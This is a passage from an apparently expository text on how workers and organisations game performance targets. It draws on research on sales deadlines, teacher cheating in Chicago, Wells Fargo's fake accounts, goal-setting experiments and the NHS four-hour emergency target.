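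Sales can also rise before a deadline because customers like to buy then. Oyer (1998), in *Fiscal Year Ends and Nonlinear Incentive Contracts*, separated this from the effect of incentives by using the fact that companies end their fiscal (accounting) years in different months. Manufacturers' sales were higher at the end of the fiscal year and lower at the beginning than in the middle, on top of the ordinary seasonal cycle. In the estimates Steenburgh reproduces, the year-end rise and early-year fall were 5.3% and 6.4% for computers, 4.3% and 4.4% for office machines, and 6.2% and 4.1% for optical supplies.

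A rise followed by a fall of about the same size could reflect sales borrowed from the next period, or a sales team that works flat out before the deadline and rests after it. Oyer's data also did not include the pay contracts. An earlier version of the study, *The Effect of Sales Incentives on Business Seasonality* (Oyer, 1995), found that prices fell towards the end of the fiscal year in many industries, though not by enough to explain the whole effect on revenue. The results fitted a model in which every salesperson can vary effort over the year but only some can change when their customers buy.

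Steenburgh had the contracts and monthly sales figures for 2,570 salespeople at an office equipment maker between 1999 and 2001. The firm paid a bonus for meeting each of the first three quarterly quotas and another for meeting the full-year quota, plus a higher commission rate on sales beyond the full-year quota. Steenburgh used the sales of outside dealers to account for customers' buying habits, because the dealers had no incentive to crowd their sales into the end of a quarter.

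The answer depended heavily on what counted as an ordinary month. In an analysis of year-end effects alone, December was about 20% above the baseline and January about 29% below it, which suggests borrowing from January. But that baseline was too high because it included March, June and September, when people were chasing their quarterly bonuses. Once Steenburgh allowed for those months, December was about 77% above the baseline and January about 31% below it, and no significant dip followed the quarterly bonuses. The January fall was 41% as large as the December rise. Steenburgh concluded that the bonuses mainly made people work harder.

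This corrects the simple reading of Oyer's figures, but it may make bonuses look better than they are. If salespeople coast in October because the deadline is far away, they sell less that month than they would have under a steady commission, and December looks better by comparison. The dealers' sales help account for customers' buying cycles, but they can't show how hard the same salespeople would have worked under another scheme.

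People may also bunch at a cut-off for reasons other than money. Kuhn and Yu studied sales teams whose pay had a target with a bonus, followed by two higher points where the commission rate rose but there was no bonus. In a standard model, nobody should aim to finish at either higher point, because if a sale was worth making at the old rate, the next one should be worth making at the better rate. Yet the teams bunched there, especially the larger and more experienced ones. Kuhn and Yu argue that teams used the points as shared goals to motivate and coordinate their members.

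### Would a straight line fix it?

Jensen wants firms to stop using targets in pay. In the typical executive scheme he describes, managers get no bonus below 80% of the target and a lump sum at 80%. The bonus then rises with performance until it is capped at 120%. Managers just below 80% pull profits forward from next year. Those who can't reach 80% take what accountants call a "big bath" by moving next year's expenses into this year, since they get no bonus however low this year's profits fall.

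Jensen watched one company try both. In September, its top managers announced a 10% price rise from 2 January, which gave customers a reason to order early. By November it was clear that the managers would miss their bonuses anyway, and they announced the largest quarterly loss in the company's history.

If pay rises in a straight line with profit, a given profit earns the same bonus wherever the target sits. Managers then gain nothing by shifting results between years, except getting some of the money sooner, and have no financial reason to lie about what they can achieve. Jensen gives the example of a regional sales head at a drinks company who forecast low demand to get an easy target. The operations staff believed the forecast, and the region ran out of the company's main product over a holiday season. A cut-off can therefore damage the information a firm uses for planning, as well as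 its sales.

Jensen argues that even a smooth pay curve can be gamed. Suppose a manager earns $10,000 for reaching 80% of the budget, $12,000 for 100% and $20,000 for 120%. Two years at 100% pay $24,000 in total, while a year at 80% followed by one at 120% pays $30,000 for the same total performance. Chrysler used a similar scheme for its dealers in 2001. They earned nothing below 75% of a monthly sales target, $150 a car from there up to the target, $250 a car once they reached it and $500 a car above 110%. In April the company's sales fell by 18%, while the industry's fell by about 10%. Jensen guesses that dealers who were going to miss the target held sales back for May. Chrysler's chief executive blamed difficulty in understanding the programme, and one dealer said that colleagues who were missing the target had cut their orders.

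Jensen suggests that straight-line pay would raise productivity by 50% to 100% where such gaming exists. He relies mainly on estimates by Donald Roy, who worked in one machine shop for almost a year and published his findings in 1952. Those estimates are far too little evidence for a figure covering the whole economy, and Jensen acknowledges that nobody has good estimates of the total cost.

There is a lot more evidence that goals motivate people. Jensen quotes a review by the psychologist Edwin Locke that counted more than 500 studies of goal setting, about 90% with positive results. One survey put the average improvement in real organisations at 16%. Jensen replies that the costs of gaming rarely show up in these studies, especially in short laboratory experiments where people have no time to work out how to game the target. He argues that a target is worth having only if the extra performance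 exceeds the cost of gaming, including the cost of bad forecasts. That seems the right test, but Jensen himself calls his belief that most targets would fail it a guess.

Taking the money away wouldn't remove the problem entirely. In an experiment by Maurice Schweitzer and colleagues that Jensen cites, people reported their own results on a task. Among those who had narrowly missed a goal, 48% lied when meeting it earned a reward, and 34.8% lied when it didn't. Among people in a similar position who were told only to do their best, 14.8% lied.

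Making a cut-off more motivating can also backfire. Some economists recommend paying the bonus in advance and taking it back from those who miss the target, because people hate losing money they already have. *The Negative Consequences of Loss-Framed Performance Incentives* (Pierce, Rees-Jones and Blank, 2020) tested this by randomly assigning prepaid or ordinary bonuses at 294 car dealerships. The estimates are imprecise, but they suggest that prepayment did substantial harm. The paper also shows that prepayment can strengthen the incentive to game the target.

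Cut-offs are also easy to understand. "£500 for 100 sales" is simple to remember, and Jensen accepts that a scheme won't motivate people who can't follow what drives their pay. His own plan, in which pay rises and falls in a straight line with performance, takes more explaining. People have mortgages and can't hand back salary after a bad year, so one solution is a "bonus bank", which pays out each bonus over several years and deducts any losses from the balance.

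The most direct comparison comes from a drug company that replaced its bonus plan with a commission plan. *Bonuses versus commissions* found that the bonus plan had produced less short-term revenue and more timing games, as Jensen would expect. But the commission plan caused more displacement, with salespeople neglecting more of the work that didn't count towards their pay. A quota eases that problem because salespeople who have already met their quota have no financial reason to sell more that month, so they have time for other work.

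So the choice between a cut-off and a straight line depends partly on how good the measure is. If the firm really wants only sales, stopping at 100 just hurts it, and Jensen's case is strong. But a straight line doesn't fix a distorted measure, and Jensen himself says that linear pay still needs sound measures and good controls. The call centre's pound per call was a straight line, and operators could still earn more by asking people to ring back. With a bonus for reaching sixty calls instead, they would at least have no reason to ask this of anyone after the sixtieth caller.

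## Do people who game a target know that they are doing it?

Suppose two call-centre operators both ask callers to ring back about a second problem. One does it to earn the extra pound and hopes nobody notices. The other learned to do it from a supervisor in the first week and believes that operators are supposed to handle one problem per call. The phone log looks the same for both, and their callers have to queue twice. But if a manager starts listening in, the first operator will probably stop, while the second will carry on.

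Researchers can't observe intent directly, so they have to infer it from what people do. This is easiest when the act could hardly be accidental, such as erasing a child's wrong answer and filling in the right one.

### Changing the answers

After Chicago's 1996 school reforms, teachers shifted their attention to pupils near the pass mark. Some school staff cheated. Jacob and Levitt, in *Rotten Apples* (2003), examined the answers that pupils in grades 3 to 7 gave on the city's multiple-choice tests from 1993 to 2000, covering more than 40,000 classes. They did not have the answer sheets and could not check for erasures, so they looked for classes that showed two warning signs together.

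The first sign is a jump in scores that disappears a year later, because pupils don't keep knowledge they never had. Jacob and Levitt ranked each class's average gain against other classes in the same subject, grade and year, on a scale from 0 to 1. If R₁ is the rank of this year's gain and R₂ is the rank of the same pupils' gain next year, the score for suspicious fluctuation is

R₁² + (1 − R₂)².

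A class that ranks at 0.98 one year and 0.05 the next scores about 1.86 out of a possible 2. A class with an excellent teacher might rank at 0.98 and then at 0.50, and score about 1.21.

The second sign is an odd pattern of answers. A teacher in a hurry may change many pupils' answers to the same run of questions, leaving a block of identical answers. Jacob and Levitt used past scores, later scores and background to estimate how likely each pupil was to give each answer, then searched every class for the block least likely to have arisen by chance. It is suspicious if fifteen weak pupils all get the last five hard questions right, but not if ten bright pupils all get the first five easy ones right. Three further measures picked up answers that were too similar across the class, similarity confined to certain questions, and pupils who missed easy questions but got hard ones right.

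An honest class can have strange answers or a jump in scores that later vanishes. The two signs were barely related among classes with unremarkable answers, but among those with the strangest answers, the share with a vanishing jump rose sharply. Jacob and Levitt calculated how large that share would be if the ordinary relationship still held, and counted the excess as cheating. They estimated that staff cheated on at least one of the four tests in 3.4% to 5.6% of classes a year, depending on the cut-offs for suspicion.

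That figure is probably too low. When Jacob and Levitt tested the method by altering answers themselves, it detected only 4% of simulated cases in which a teacher corrected three consecutive answers for a quarter of the class. A teacher who honestly raised half the class's scores by six questions had only a 2% chance of being wrongly flagged.

In 2002 the school system let them check their suspicions by retesting more than 100 classes a few weeks after the main test, under conditions that kept staff from cheating. The figures below show how far reading scores had risen since spring 2001. The citywide average rise on the main test was 14.3 points.

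| Type of class | Rise on the main test | Rise on the retest |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely to have cheated | 28.8 | 12.6 |
| Suspicious answers, but no large gain | 16.6 | 7.8 |
| Large gain, but no suspicious answers | 20.6 | 21.1 |
| Chosen at random (reading and maths combined) | 14.5 | 12.2 |

In the classes most likely to have cheated, more than half of the rise in scores disappeared within weeks. Pupils in the second row's classes had learned less than average, and someone seems to have erased and changed answers to hide it.

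Jacob and Levitt can't tell whether staff changed the answer sheets, gave out answers during the test or taught from a stolen copy of it. But each of these takes some deliberate effort, and the cheating followed the incentives. From 1996 the city put a school on probation if fewer than 15% of its pupils reached national norms in reading, and it soon began to hold back pupils in certain grades who scored low. In classes one standard deviation below average, one policy raised the rate of cheating on a given test by about 0.4 percentage points and the other by about 0.65, against an overall rate of 1.1%. Stronger classes, which had little to fear, showed no significant change. The paper's text attributes the larger rise to holding pupils back, but in its table the larger coefficient is for probation. Probation also fits better with The Chicago Reporter, which quotes the view that teachers were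 responding to the threat to their school. The threat was enough even though the city did not close and restaff any elementary school on probation during those years.

These figures exclude one common practice. In many classes, almost every pupil's test ended in a long string of the same letter, which suggests that the teacher had filled in the blanks or told the pupils to. Wrong answers carried no penalty, so this could only raise scores. Jacob and Levitt left it out partly because a teacher could say that filling every blank with "C" was good exam technique. Many people would call it unethical, but a teacher might do it without thinking it wrong.

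### Accounts nobody asked for

Wells Fargo, a large American bank, wanted lasting relationships with its customers and measured them largely by the number of products it sold, such as checking accounts and credit cards. In September 2016 it settled with two federal regulators and the Los Angeles City Attorney over accounts that staff had opened without permission. The Los Angeles Times' *Wells Fargo sales practices report* page reports a $185 million settlement and up to 2.1 million accounts that may have been unauthorised, about 1.5 million of them deposit accounts. The bank had dismissed about 5,300 people for sales violations between January 2011 and March 2016.

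The bank's independent directors then hired a law firm to investigate. Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017) describes sales targets that rose every year and that managers called "50/50 plans" because they expected only half the regions to meet them. Each year's target built on the previous year's sales, including accounts that customers never used, so staff had to open even more useless accounts to show growth.

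Many of the people who opened false accounts knew what they were doing. Some moved a customer's money into a new account, or briefly put in their own, to make it look as if the customer had started using it. Others entered false phone numbers so that the bank's survey team could not reach customers who might complain. One branch manager's teenage daughter had 24 accounts. A majority of the dismissed employees whose files the lawyers reviewed had admitted misconduct.

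Wells Fargo employees under investigation seldom mentioned the bonus. In early 2012 a banker who averaged about nine qualifying sales a day could earn an extra $250 a quarter, and one who averaged 13 could earn $800. Employees talked instead about fear of losing their jobs and pressure from managers, who in some areas called several times a day to ask for sales numbers. The Wells Fargo report acknowledges that these employees had an obvious reason to blame pressure rather than greed, but other witnesses supported their account. A 2004 internal memo titled "Gaming" had reached the same conclusion, warning that staff felt they "cannot make sales goals without gaming the system".

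The directors had a stake in how they told the story. *One Take on the Report of the Independent Directors of Wells Fargo* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) points out that they published their report two weeks before shareholders voted on whether to keep them, and calls such investigations only nominally independent. This is a good reason to distrust the report's mild criticism of the board, but it matters less for the account of what happened in the branches, where the evidence includes more than 1,000 individual case files.

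Those files also describe people whose state of mind is harder to judge. In Arizona, managers taught staff to sell a customer several accounts on the same day by inventing reasons the customer needed them, and some bankers felt "a bit uncomfortable" about it. An East Coast manager had learned on the West Coast to present debit cards as "coming with" an account, as though the customer had no choice. A recruit who learns that phrase from a boss may well believe it.

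### Eight words when the target was nine

An experiment can give better evidence of intent, because the experimenter knows what each person really achieved. The lying rates that Jensen quotes come from *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior* (Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma, 2004), which uses "goal", the psychologists' term, for what this reference calls a target. In each of seven rounds, 154 students had one minute to make as many words as they could from seven letters. The experimenters told one group to do its best and gave a second group a target of nine words a round, which only about one person in ten could reach. The third group had the same target and earned $2 each time they met it.

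The students then checked their own work, with dictionaries and plenty of time, while the experimenters were out of the room. Those in the paid group had received an envelope of 14 one-dollar bills at the start, and they kept what they had earned and returned the rest. Everyone put their words in one sealed box and their claims in another. The students didn't know that a final round that resembled practice had used different letters for each person, which let the experimenters match each person's words to their claims without learning anyone's name.

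Among students told to do their best, 10.5% falsely claimed at least once to have reached nine words. The figure was 22.7% among students given nine words as a target, and 30.2% among those also offered money for reaching it. The experiment is good evidence that a target encourages false claims, but it is weak evidence that paying people to reach the target encourages more of them, because the gap between the last two figures could easily be chance.

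In Jensen's percentages, false claims were most common after a near miss. The percentages cover only the rounds in which students made exactly eight valid words, about 30 rounds per group, and the same student can be counted more than once.

Schweitzer and colleagues tested whether the students had simply miscounted by comparing errors in both directions. Careless students should wrongly report falling short of nine words about as often as they wrongly report reaching nine. That was true of the students told to do their best, but those given a target wrongly claimed success clearly more often than they wrongly reported failure.

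False claims clustered just below the target, which rules out random carelessness but doesn't quite prove that people lied. Suppose a student has written nine words and doubts one of them. A student with nothing at stake might look it up, while a student who wants to reach nine might decide that it is surely a word and not check the dictionary. Both would say they had been honest, but only the second would make errors that were all in their own favor. The clustering fits this explanation as well as it fits lying.

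The envelopes suggest that most students cared about having an excuse for taking money. Anyone in the paid group could have pocketed all $14 without risk, but apart from one student who took a single extra dollar, nobody kept money for a round they admitted missing. Students who wanted more than they had earned claimed to have succeeded in more rounds than they had.

*Motivated to disengage*, a later paper on the same problem, argues that the desire for rewards is an incomplete explanation. It looks instead at people who are so committed to a target that they switch off their usual moral standards to reach it. This is plausible, and would put many cases somewhere between lying and confusion. But the word experiment doesn't support it, because students who made false claims were no more committed to the target beforehand than those who didn't.

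### The argument over targets

Two of the three experimenters later co-wrote a broader attack on goal setting, *Goals Gone Wild* (Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2009). It accepts that specific, challenging targets can improve performance, but argues that researchers have overstated the benefits and largely ignored the harm. Edwin Locke and Gary Latham, the psychologists most responsible for goal-setting theory, replied with *Has Goal Setting Gone Wild, or Have Its Attackers Abandoned Good Scholarship?* They accused the critics of relying on anecdotes and misreporting earlier research. The critics answered with *On Good Scholarship, Goal Setting, and Scholars Gone Wild* (2009).

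Locke and Latham have far more data for their central claim that targets raise performance, though the paper on the word experiment lists some exceptions. Targets raised performance less on certain complex tasks and among people who never accepted the target. In negotiations, they helped individuals but reduced the joint profit.

Critics of *Goals Gone Wild* also have a point that a single anecdote can't show how often targets lead to fraud. Penn Today reports that a prime example in the paper is Enron, the energy-trading company that collapsed amid an accounting scandal. Enron had aggressive targets, but so have many companies that never falsified anything.

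The critics have better evidence for their narrower claim, that targets lead some people to misreport their results. That evidence comes from an experiment with a comparison group. The many studies in which targets raised performance don't contradict the claim because, as Jensen noted, they rarely detect gaming.

The word experiment contains figures that help both sides. Students told to do their best reached nine words in 12.0% of rounds and claimed to in 13.5%. Students with a target and money reached it in 24.3% of rounds and claimed to in 33.3%. A manager who saw only the claims would think that the paid target had raised the success rate by about 20 percentage points. The true difference was about 12, so roughly three-fifths of the apparent improvement was real. (The groups did not differ significantly in the average number of words they made, though a one-minute limit leaves little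 room for extra effort.)

The critics use the word "over-prescribing" in their subtitle, which implies that managers set too many targets. Whether they do depends on Jensen's question of whether the extra performance outweighs the harm from gaming. Neither side has answered that for ordinary workplaces, where a false claim may cost far more than $2 and people are much more likely to get caught.

### An award that slowed down the laundry

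People can also respond to a reward in ways that damage the work without deceiving anyone. To reduce lateness, managers at one of an American laundry company's five plants publicly recognised, each month, every worker who had arrived on time every day and had no unexcused absences. One of those workers won a $75 gift card in a draw. Roberto (2013) reports in *The Dark Side of Employee Awards* that senior executives dropped the award after a little under a year because they thought it rewarded behaviour they should be able to expect.

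*Motivational Spillovers from Awards* (Gubler, Larkin and Pierce, 2016) compared the change at this plant with the change at the other four over the same period. Workers who had often been late became more punctual, as the managers had hoped. But they also learned the rules. *Employee recognition programs can reduce firm-level productivity* (PsyPost, 2016), a university press release about the study, reports that they used sick days to stay eligible. A worker who expected to be twenty minutes late could keep a clean record by calling in sick, and the plant then lost a whole shift. Once workers became ineligible for the month, they went back to arriving late.

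Those workers presumably knew what they were doing. The larger loss came from workers who had no need to game the award. Those whose attendance had been above average before the award became 8% less efficient at doing laundry, which the award didn't cover. They also started arriving late more often in months when they were no longer eligible. Overall, the award reduced the plant's daily productivity by 1.4%, even though the prize was only $75 a month.

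Gubler and colleagues think the punctual workers felt the award was unfair because they had come in on time for years without thanks, and now the plant was celebrating people who had managed it for a month. Nobody falsified a record or exploited a rule. If the researchers are right, some of these workers may not have noticed that they were working more slowly.

The plant chose to introduce the award, so something else that happened there at the same time could in principle explain the results. But it would have to have slowed the most punctual workers in particular, which makes coincidence less likely. The fairness explanation is less certain, because attendance and output figures don't measure resentment.

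Robinson, Gallus and colleagues (2018) offer a different explanation in *The Demotivating Effect (and Unintended Message) of Awards*. They found that attendance fell after schools stopped offering an award for it. In their surveys, an award seemed to suggest that perfect attendance was neither normal nor expected. A laundry worker could draw the same conclusion and relax without feeling any grievance. *When Bonuses Backfire*, by Sliwka, Vogelsang and Alfitian, also reports discouraging results, from a randomised trial of attendance bonuses with 346 apprentices at a retail chain.

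### When the measure becomes the job

Unlike the Chicago teachers who changed students' answers, some people no longer see a difference between the measure and the goal. Accounting researchers call this *surrogation*. A call-centre manager may start out wanting to solve problems and counting closed calls as a rough guide, but after a few years describe the job as closing calls. The manager would then sincerely oppose a change that solved more problems but lowered the count.

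Surrogation is hard to distinguish from self-interest, because a manager who is paid per closed call has a good reason to defend the count whether or not they remember what it was for. The difference is easier to see in a decision that doesn't affect the manager's pay. Suppose the bonus has ended and the manager can spend a small budget either on fixing the billing system, which causes half of the complaints, or on software that ends calls faster. A manager who only wanted the money should now choose the billing system, while one who has come to believe in the count will still buy the software.

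Willie Choi, Gary Hecht and William Tayler ran experiments in which people played managers at an invented company with a stated strategy. In *Lost in Translation* (2012), they found that participants paid on one measure of the strategy were more inclined to act as if the measure were the strategy than participants paid on several. In *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (2013), they found less of this tendency, called surrogation, among people who had helped choose the strategy than among people who had simply received it.

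Ridgway disliked the guesswork that comes with several measures, but it may be what helps. When three measures conflict, people have to ask what the measures are all meant to represent, whereas they can chase a single number without thinking about that.

These experiments show that surrogation can develop quickly in people who have never used the measure before, but not how common it is at work. Managers use a measure for years, which could make surrogation much stronger, but they also meet angry customers, who regularly remind them of what the measure leaves out.

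In a 2019 *Harvard Business Review* article, Tayler and Michael Harris used Wells Fargo as a leading example of surrogation. On their account, the bank's strategy was to build long-term relationships with customers, and the number of products per customer replaced that strategy. Their explanation doesn't fit the bankers who invented phone numbers to keep customers away from a survey, because those bankers knew the customers were unhappy.

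The explanation fits the executives better, though not completely. Carrie Tolstedt, who later ran the retail bank, wrote in 2004 that paying bankers for daily sales alone was "asking for trouble". Senior managers called accounts that customers didn't want or use "slippage", and the head of planning reportedly thought it acceptable to sell ten poor accounts to get one good one. These remarks show that they still knew the difference between an account and a satisfied customer, but made a bad bet that the good accounts would pay for the rest.

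Wells Fargo's leaders more clearly misunderstood another number. In 2013 the chief executive, John Stumpf, asked how many people the bank was dismissing for sales violations and was told about 1% of the retail bank's staff. He and his colleagues took this as proof that the vast majority were honest. But the figure counted only people who had been caught, and the Wells Fargo report points out that 1% a year adds up to more than 1% over time. The bank's auditors made a similar mistake. They rated the controls "Effective" because investigators were finding violations and the bank was dismissing the people responsible, and they judged the bonus plans sound after reading the documents without interviewing any bankers. The executives and auditors had good reason to want the truth, and there is little sign that they deliberately deceived themselves.

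### What punishment can reach

Punishment is most likely to work on people who know they are cheating and believe they might be caught. After the Chicago retests, the city opened investigations into 29 classes. Jacob and Levitt's *To Catch a Cheat*, published in Education Next, reports preliminary analysis suggesting that cheating fell the following year. They thought ordinary precautions, like those used for university entrance tests, could nearly eliminate this kind of cheating at low cost. This fits their data, in which staff were 65% less likely to cheat in classes that mixed two grades, where pupils sat different papers and a cheat would have needed two sets of answers.

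Wells Fargo punished people too, and for years it didn't help. Sales-related dismissals and resignations rose from 61 in one quarter of 2007 to 447 in the last quarter of 2013, while allegations rose from 288 to 1,469. Part of the reason is that honest bankers could also lose their jobs if they missed their targets. Suppose a banker sees a 30% chance of being dismissed for missing the target and a 5% chance of being dismissed for opening a false account. The threat of dismissal is then a reason to cheat. Allegations fell after 2013, when the bank was watching more closely and had slowed the growth of its targets, but nobody can say which mattered more because it did both at once. The 2004 memo had already recommended lowering or dropping the targets and no longer dismissing people for missing them, and noted that two other banks had far fewer such dismissals after changing their incentive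 schemes.

There was nobody to punish for most of the damage at the laundry. A manager could have tightened the sick-day rules, but no rule would have made the punctual workers feel appreciated again.

Threats are even less effective against surrogation. An operator who believes that one problem per call is the proper way to work won't think a memo about cheating applies to them, and will keep asking callers with a second problem to ring back. Disciplining people for a low count would probably strengthen the belief that the count is what matters. It would make more sense to play the operator recordings of both of a caller's conversations, point out the wait between them, and ask what the caller had wanted.

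## Can a target be gamed and still improve what matters?

Paying for measured results can work, despite the problems at Wells Fargo and the laundry. In 1994 Safelite, the largest installer of car glass in the United States, began paying its installers per window, and both the company and its workers earned more.

### Paying by the window

Until then, Safelite had paid its installers by the hour. Over 18 months, it moved them to a piece rate that averaged $20 per window fitted. Installers whose piece-rate earnings for a week came to less than about $11 an hour got that hourly rate instead. A computer system already recorded what each installer had fitted. *Performance Pay and Productivity* (Lazear, 1996) used those records to follow 3,707 installers, most of whom worked under both pay schemes, over 19 months.

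Installers averaged 2.69 windows a day on hourly pay and 3.23 on piece rates. That comparison ignores the weather, which affects how much glass gets broken. Once Lazear allowed for the month and year, the gain was about 36%. (The estimate is a coefficient of 0.36 on the logarithm of output. Converted exactly, that is a rise of 43%, close to the 44% that Lazear (2000) gives in the published version.)

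Part of the gain came from a change in who worked at Safelite. When Lazear compared each installer with their own earlier output, the gain fell to about 20%, so a little over half of the improvement came from people fitting more windows than they used to. Much of the rest came from selection, because the fastest installers now had more reason to stay than the slower ones. Safelite benefited either way, but the difference matters to anyone who hopes to copy the result, because if every glass company switched to piece rates, they couldn't all end up with the fastest installers.

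The same installer's pay rose by 9.6%, about half as much as output, and the labour cost of a window fell from $44.48 to $35.23. The gain in output was larger after a year than at the start. Lazear takes this as evidence that the scheme's novelty didn't cause the gain, though he notes that the gain could have grown because slower workers left.

A piece rate gives installers a reason to rush, and a badly fitted windscreen can break. Most such faults show up quickly, and the company knows who did the job. Safelite made that installer refit the windscreen unpaid, and buy the replacement glass, before taking on any more paid work. Under a second system, a randomly chosen colleague from the same shop had to do the repair unpaid. Colleagues knew who was at fault, and they pressed anyone who caused too many repairs to improve or resign. Both systems discouraged careless work, but the 1996 paper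 gives no figures for breakages, and neither system would catch a fault that took years to appear.

Lazear writes that the data from Safelite "unambiguously refuted" the claim that paying for output can reduce output. One company's data can't refute that claim for work in general, and elsewhere in the paper Lazear himself calls Safelite a single data point where the case for piece rates was especially strong. He doubts that piece rates suit managerial and professional jobs as well.

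### Quantity and quality in other studies

Safelite's gain is far above the average. A 1998 meta-analysis by Jenkins and colleagues pooled the results of 47 studies of cash incentives for individual adults. Condly (2003) reports that the incentives had a correlation of 0.34 with the quantity of work and 0.08 with its quality, and translates these into increases of 12% and 3%.

This is roughly what the multitask model would predict if quantity is usually easier to measure than quality. But quality didn't fall on average, although a strong version of the argument against incentives would suggest that it should. The average may hide large differences between schemes, since one that rewarded quality could cancel out one that damaged it.

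*Intrinsic Motivation and Extrinsic Incentives Jointly Predict Performance* (Cerasoli, Nicklin and Ford, 2014) pooled four decades of research and also separated quality from quantity. According to a summary by ScienceForWork, the researchers found that people's own interest in the work probably matters more when the task is complex or creative. The summary also says that bonuses and commissions tied directly to output may weaken the link between that interest and performance.

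A newer meta-analysis of economics experiments by Irsova and colleagues corrects for publication bias, the tendency of journals to favour striking results. After this correction, financial incentives still had a positive effect in laboratory experiments on average, but a weak one. The effect at Safelite may have been larger because installers on an hourly wage had room to work a bit faster throughout the week, while people who have agreed to spend half an hour on a researcher's task are already trying.

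### Four hours in the emergency department

England's National Health Service (NHS) is a harder test, because hospitals there did game the target. From 2004 they had to admit, discharge or transfer 98% of emergency patients within four hours of arrival. The government lowered the target to 95% in 2010. Managers who kept missing it were likely to lose their jobs. By 2011 a hospital that missed it in a given week also paid a fine of about $300 for each late patient, more than twice what it received for treating an average one. Emergency departments installed computer systems that flagged patients as they approached the four-hour limit.

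The reported figures improved quickly. Bevan and Hood cite the National Audit Office, which found that 23% of patients spent more than four hours in the department in 2002 but only 5.3% did in the spring of 2004, even though more people were coming in. In 2004/05, the official figure for patients dealt with in time was 96%, but only 77% of patients in a survey said they had been, up from 69% in a survey two years earlier. If the two surveys are comparable, patients noticed an improvement too, but their figures were lower than the hospitals' both times.

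Bevan and Hood list five responses that they count as gaming:

- Departures peaked at the four-hour mark.
- Hospitals brought in extra staff for the period when the government was measuring.
- They cancelled operations scheduled for the same period.
- They kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until they were confident of seeing them within four hours.
- To meet a related limit of 12 hours on waiting for a bed, they put trolleys in hallways and called them beds.

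These responses differ a lot in how much they harm patients, but the peak alone, like the spike at 100 sales, doesn't show how staff met the target. Extra staff do treat people faster, though only while they are there. Cancelling operations is displacement, which shifts the harm to other patients. Holding patients in ambulances is the most worrying, because an ambulance parked outside a hospital can't answer another call. Bevan and Hood cite one fatal case of ambulance delay.

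They concluded that nobody knew how much of the improvement was genuine, because nobody systematically audited the figures. Kelman and Friedman (2009), in *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, looked for harm in data from all 155 English hospital trusts (the bodies that run NHS hospitals). They found dramatic improvements in waiting times between 2003 and 2006, and no evidence of the harmful side effects that critics had predicted. This doesn't contradict the accounts of queuing ambulances, since harm limited to a few places or weeks can easily fail to show up in figures for whole trusts, though serious harm across most of the country would have been more likely to appear.

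### Did the target save lives?

Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, asked whether the target made patients more likely to survive. They used the peak in records of 24.7 million visits between April 2011 and March 2013, because they had no reliable waiting times from before 2004 and every English hospital faced the target, which left no group for comparison.

They first used the bunching method to estimate how long patients would have stayed without the target, assuming it could have affected only stays of 180 to 400 minutes. By this estimate, the target cut the average stay by 21 minutes for patients in that range, and by 59 minutes for those it moved from above the time limit to below it.

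Deaths are harder to compare, because the patients the target moved forward would have been sicker than those who would have left in the fourth hour anyway. Suppose that without the target, 2% of patients who leave in the fourth hour die within 30 days, and 4% of those who leave later do. The target then moves enough of the later patients into the fourth hour to make up half of its departures. If faster care makes no difference, mixing the two groups should raise the fourth-hour death rate to 3%. If the actual rate is 2.6%, the target has cut the death rate by 0.4 percentage points.

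Those figures are invented, but the real result was similar. Deaths within 30 days were 0.4 percentage points lower than expected from mixing alone, a fall of 14%. After a year the difference was about 3%. *The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives* (2020), from the Institute for Fiscal Studies, where two of the three researchers worked, puts the reduction at around 15,000 deaths in 2012–13.

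The same records show gaming, or something close to it. The target raised hospital admissions by 12% among the patients it affected, yet Gruber and colleagues found no significant increase in procedures or in days spent in hospital. Hospitals apparently admitted many of these patients mainly to meet the target. The government still paid for the admissions, and costs rose by about 5%. Assuming that the benefit lasted only one year, Gruber and colleagues calculate a cost of $43,000 per year of life saved, slightly above the $28,000 to $42,000 range they give as the British benchmark for good value.

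The extra admissions don't seem to explain the fall in deaths. Deaths fell most for the diagnoses where waits fell most, and the benefit was about the same on days when full wards limited extra admissions. The largest reductions in deaths were for conditions such as sepsis and stroke, where quick treatment is known to help, while cancer deaths did not change significantly. In a summary on VoxEU, the researchers acknowledge that these comparisons can't prove that shorter waits were the cause.

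### How far to trust the estimate

The method assumes that the patients whom staff hurried through were typical of all those who would otherwise have stayed past four hours. If doctors had picked out the healthier ones, the death rate in the fourth hour would look low even if the target saved nobody. Gruber and colleagues checked this by comparing patient characteristics that the target couldn't affect. The hurried patients were no different in age or in how often they came by ambulance, but they had slightly worse medical histories, which would make the target look less effective than it was. A combined prediction of each patient's risk of death showed no significant difference. These checks are reassuring, though staff can see things about a patient that the records leave out.

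The method also assumes that the target didn't affect anyone who would have left within three hours. Doctors did take time from new arrivals to deal with patients close to the limit, but Gruber and colleagues found this only among new arrivals likely to stay more than three hours.

Hospitals could also have entered false waiting times. In honest records, the last digit of the wait in minutes should be spread evenly from 0 to 9. By this test, staff had miscoded fewer than 1% of visits, although careful falsification could go undetected. In 2011/12, 23% of hospitals missed the target by less than two percentage points, which is stronger evidence against falsification. If falsifying a few waiting times had been easy and safe, more of these hospitals would presumably have done it to avoid the fines.

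The size of the effect is most open to doubt, because 14% is a lot for an average saving of 21 minutes. Other evidence supports the direction of the effect. HealthExec's *Patients waiting 5-plus hours in the ED before hospital admission* reports on a study of more than five million English patients, which found one extra death for every 82 people who waited six to eight hours for admission. But the patients who waited longer may also have differed from the others in other ways.

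The estimate also doesn't cover everything the target did. It compares hospitals in 2011–13 with the same hospitals, staff and computers without the four-hour target, so it leaves out the changes hospitals made when the target was introduced. Boyle and Mason recount in *What has the 4-hour access standard achieved?* that trusts had to put a lot of resources into their emergency departments at that time. Some of those resources presumably had other uses, and a patient whose operation was cancelled as a result would not appear in the emergency records. Boyle and Mason suggest that one might have expected pilot sites. Trying the target in some hospitals first would have shown its effects much more directly.

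### With the target and without it

A target can be gamed and still improve what matters because people usually respond to it in several ways at once. Suppose 100 patients a week would stay past four hours in an emergency department with no target. With a target, staff treat 40 of them faster and move another 20 to a ward for no medical reason. The reported number of long stays falls by 60, which overstates the benefit because only 40 patients were treated faster. But the 20 needless admissions alone don't show that the target is a sham. To judge the target, we should compare how patients fare with it and how they would have fared without it, counting the cost of the 20 admissions and any harm to patients elsewhere.

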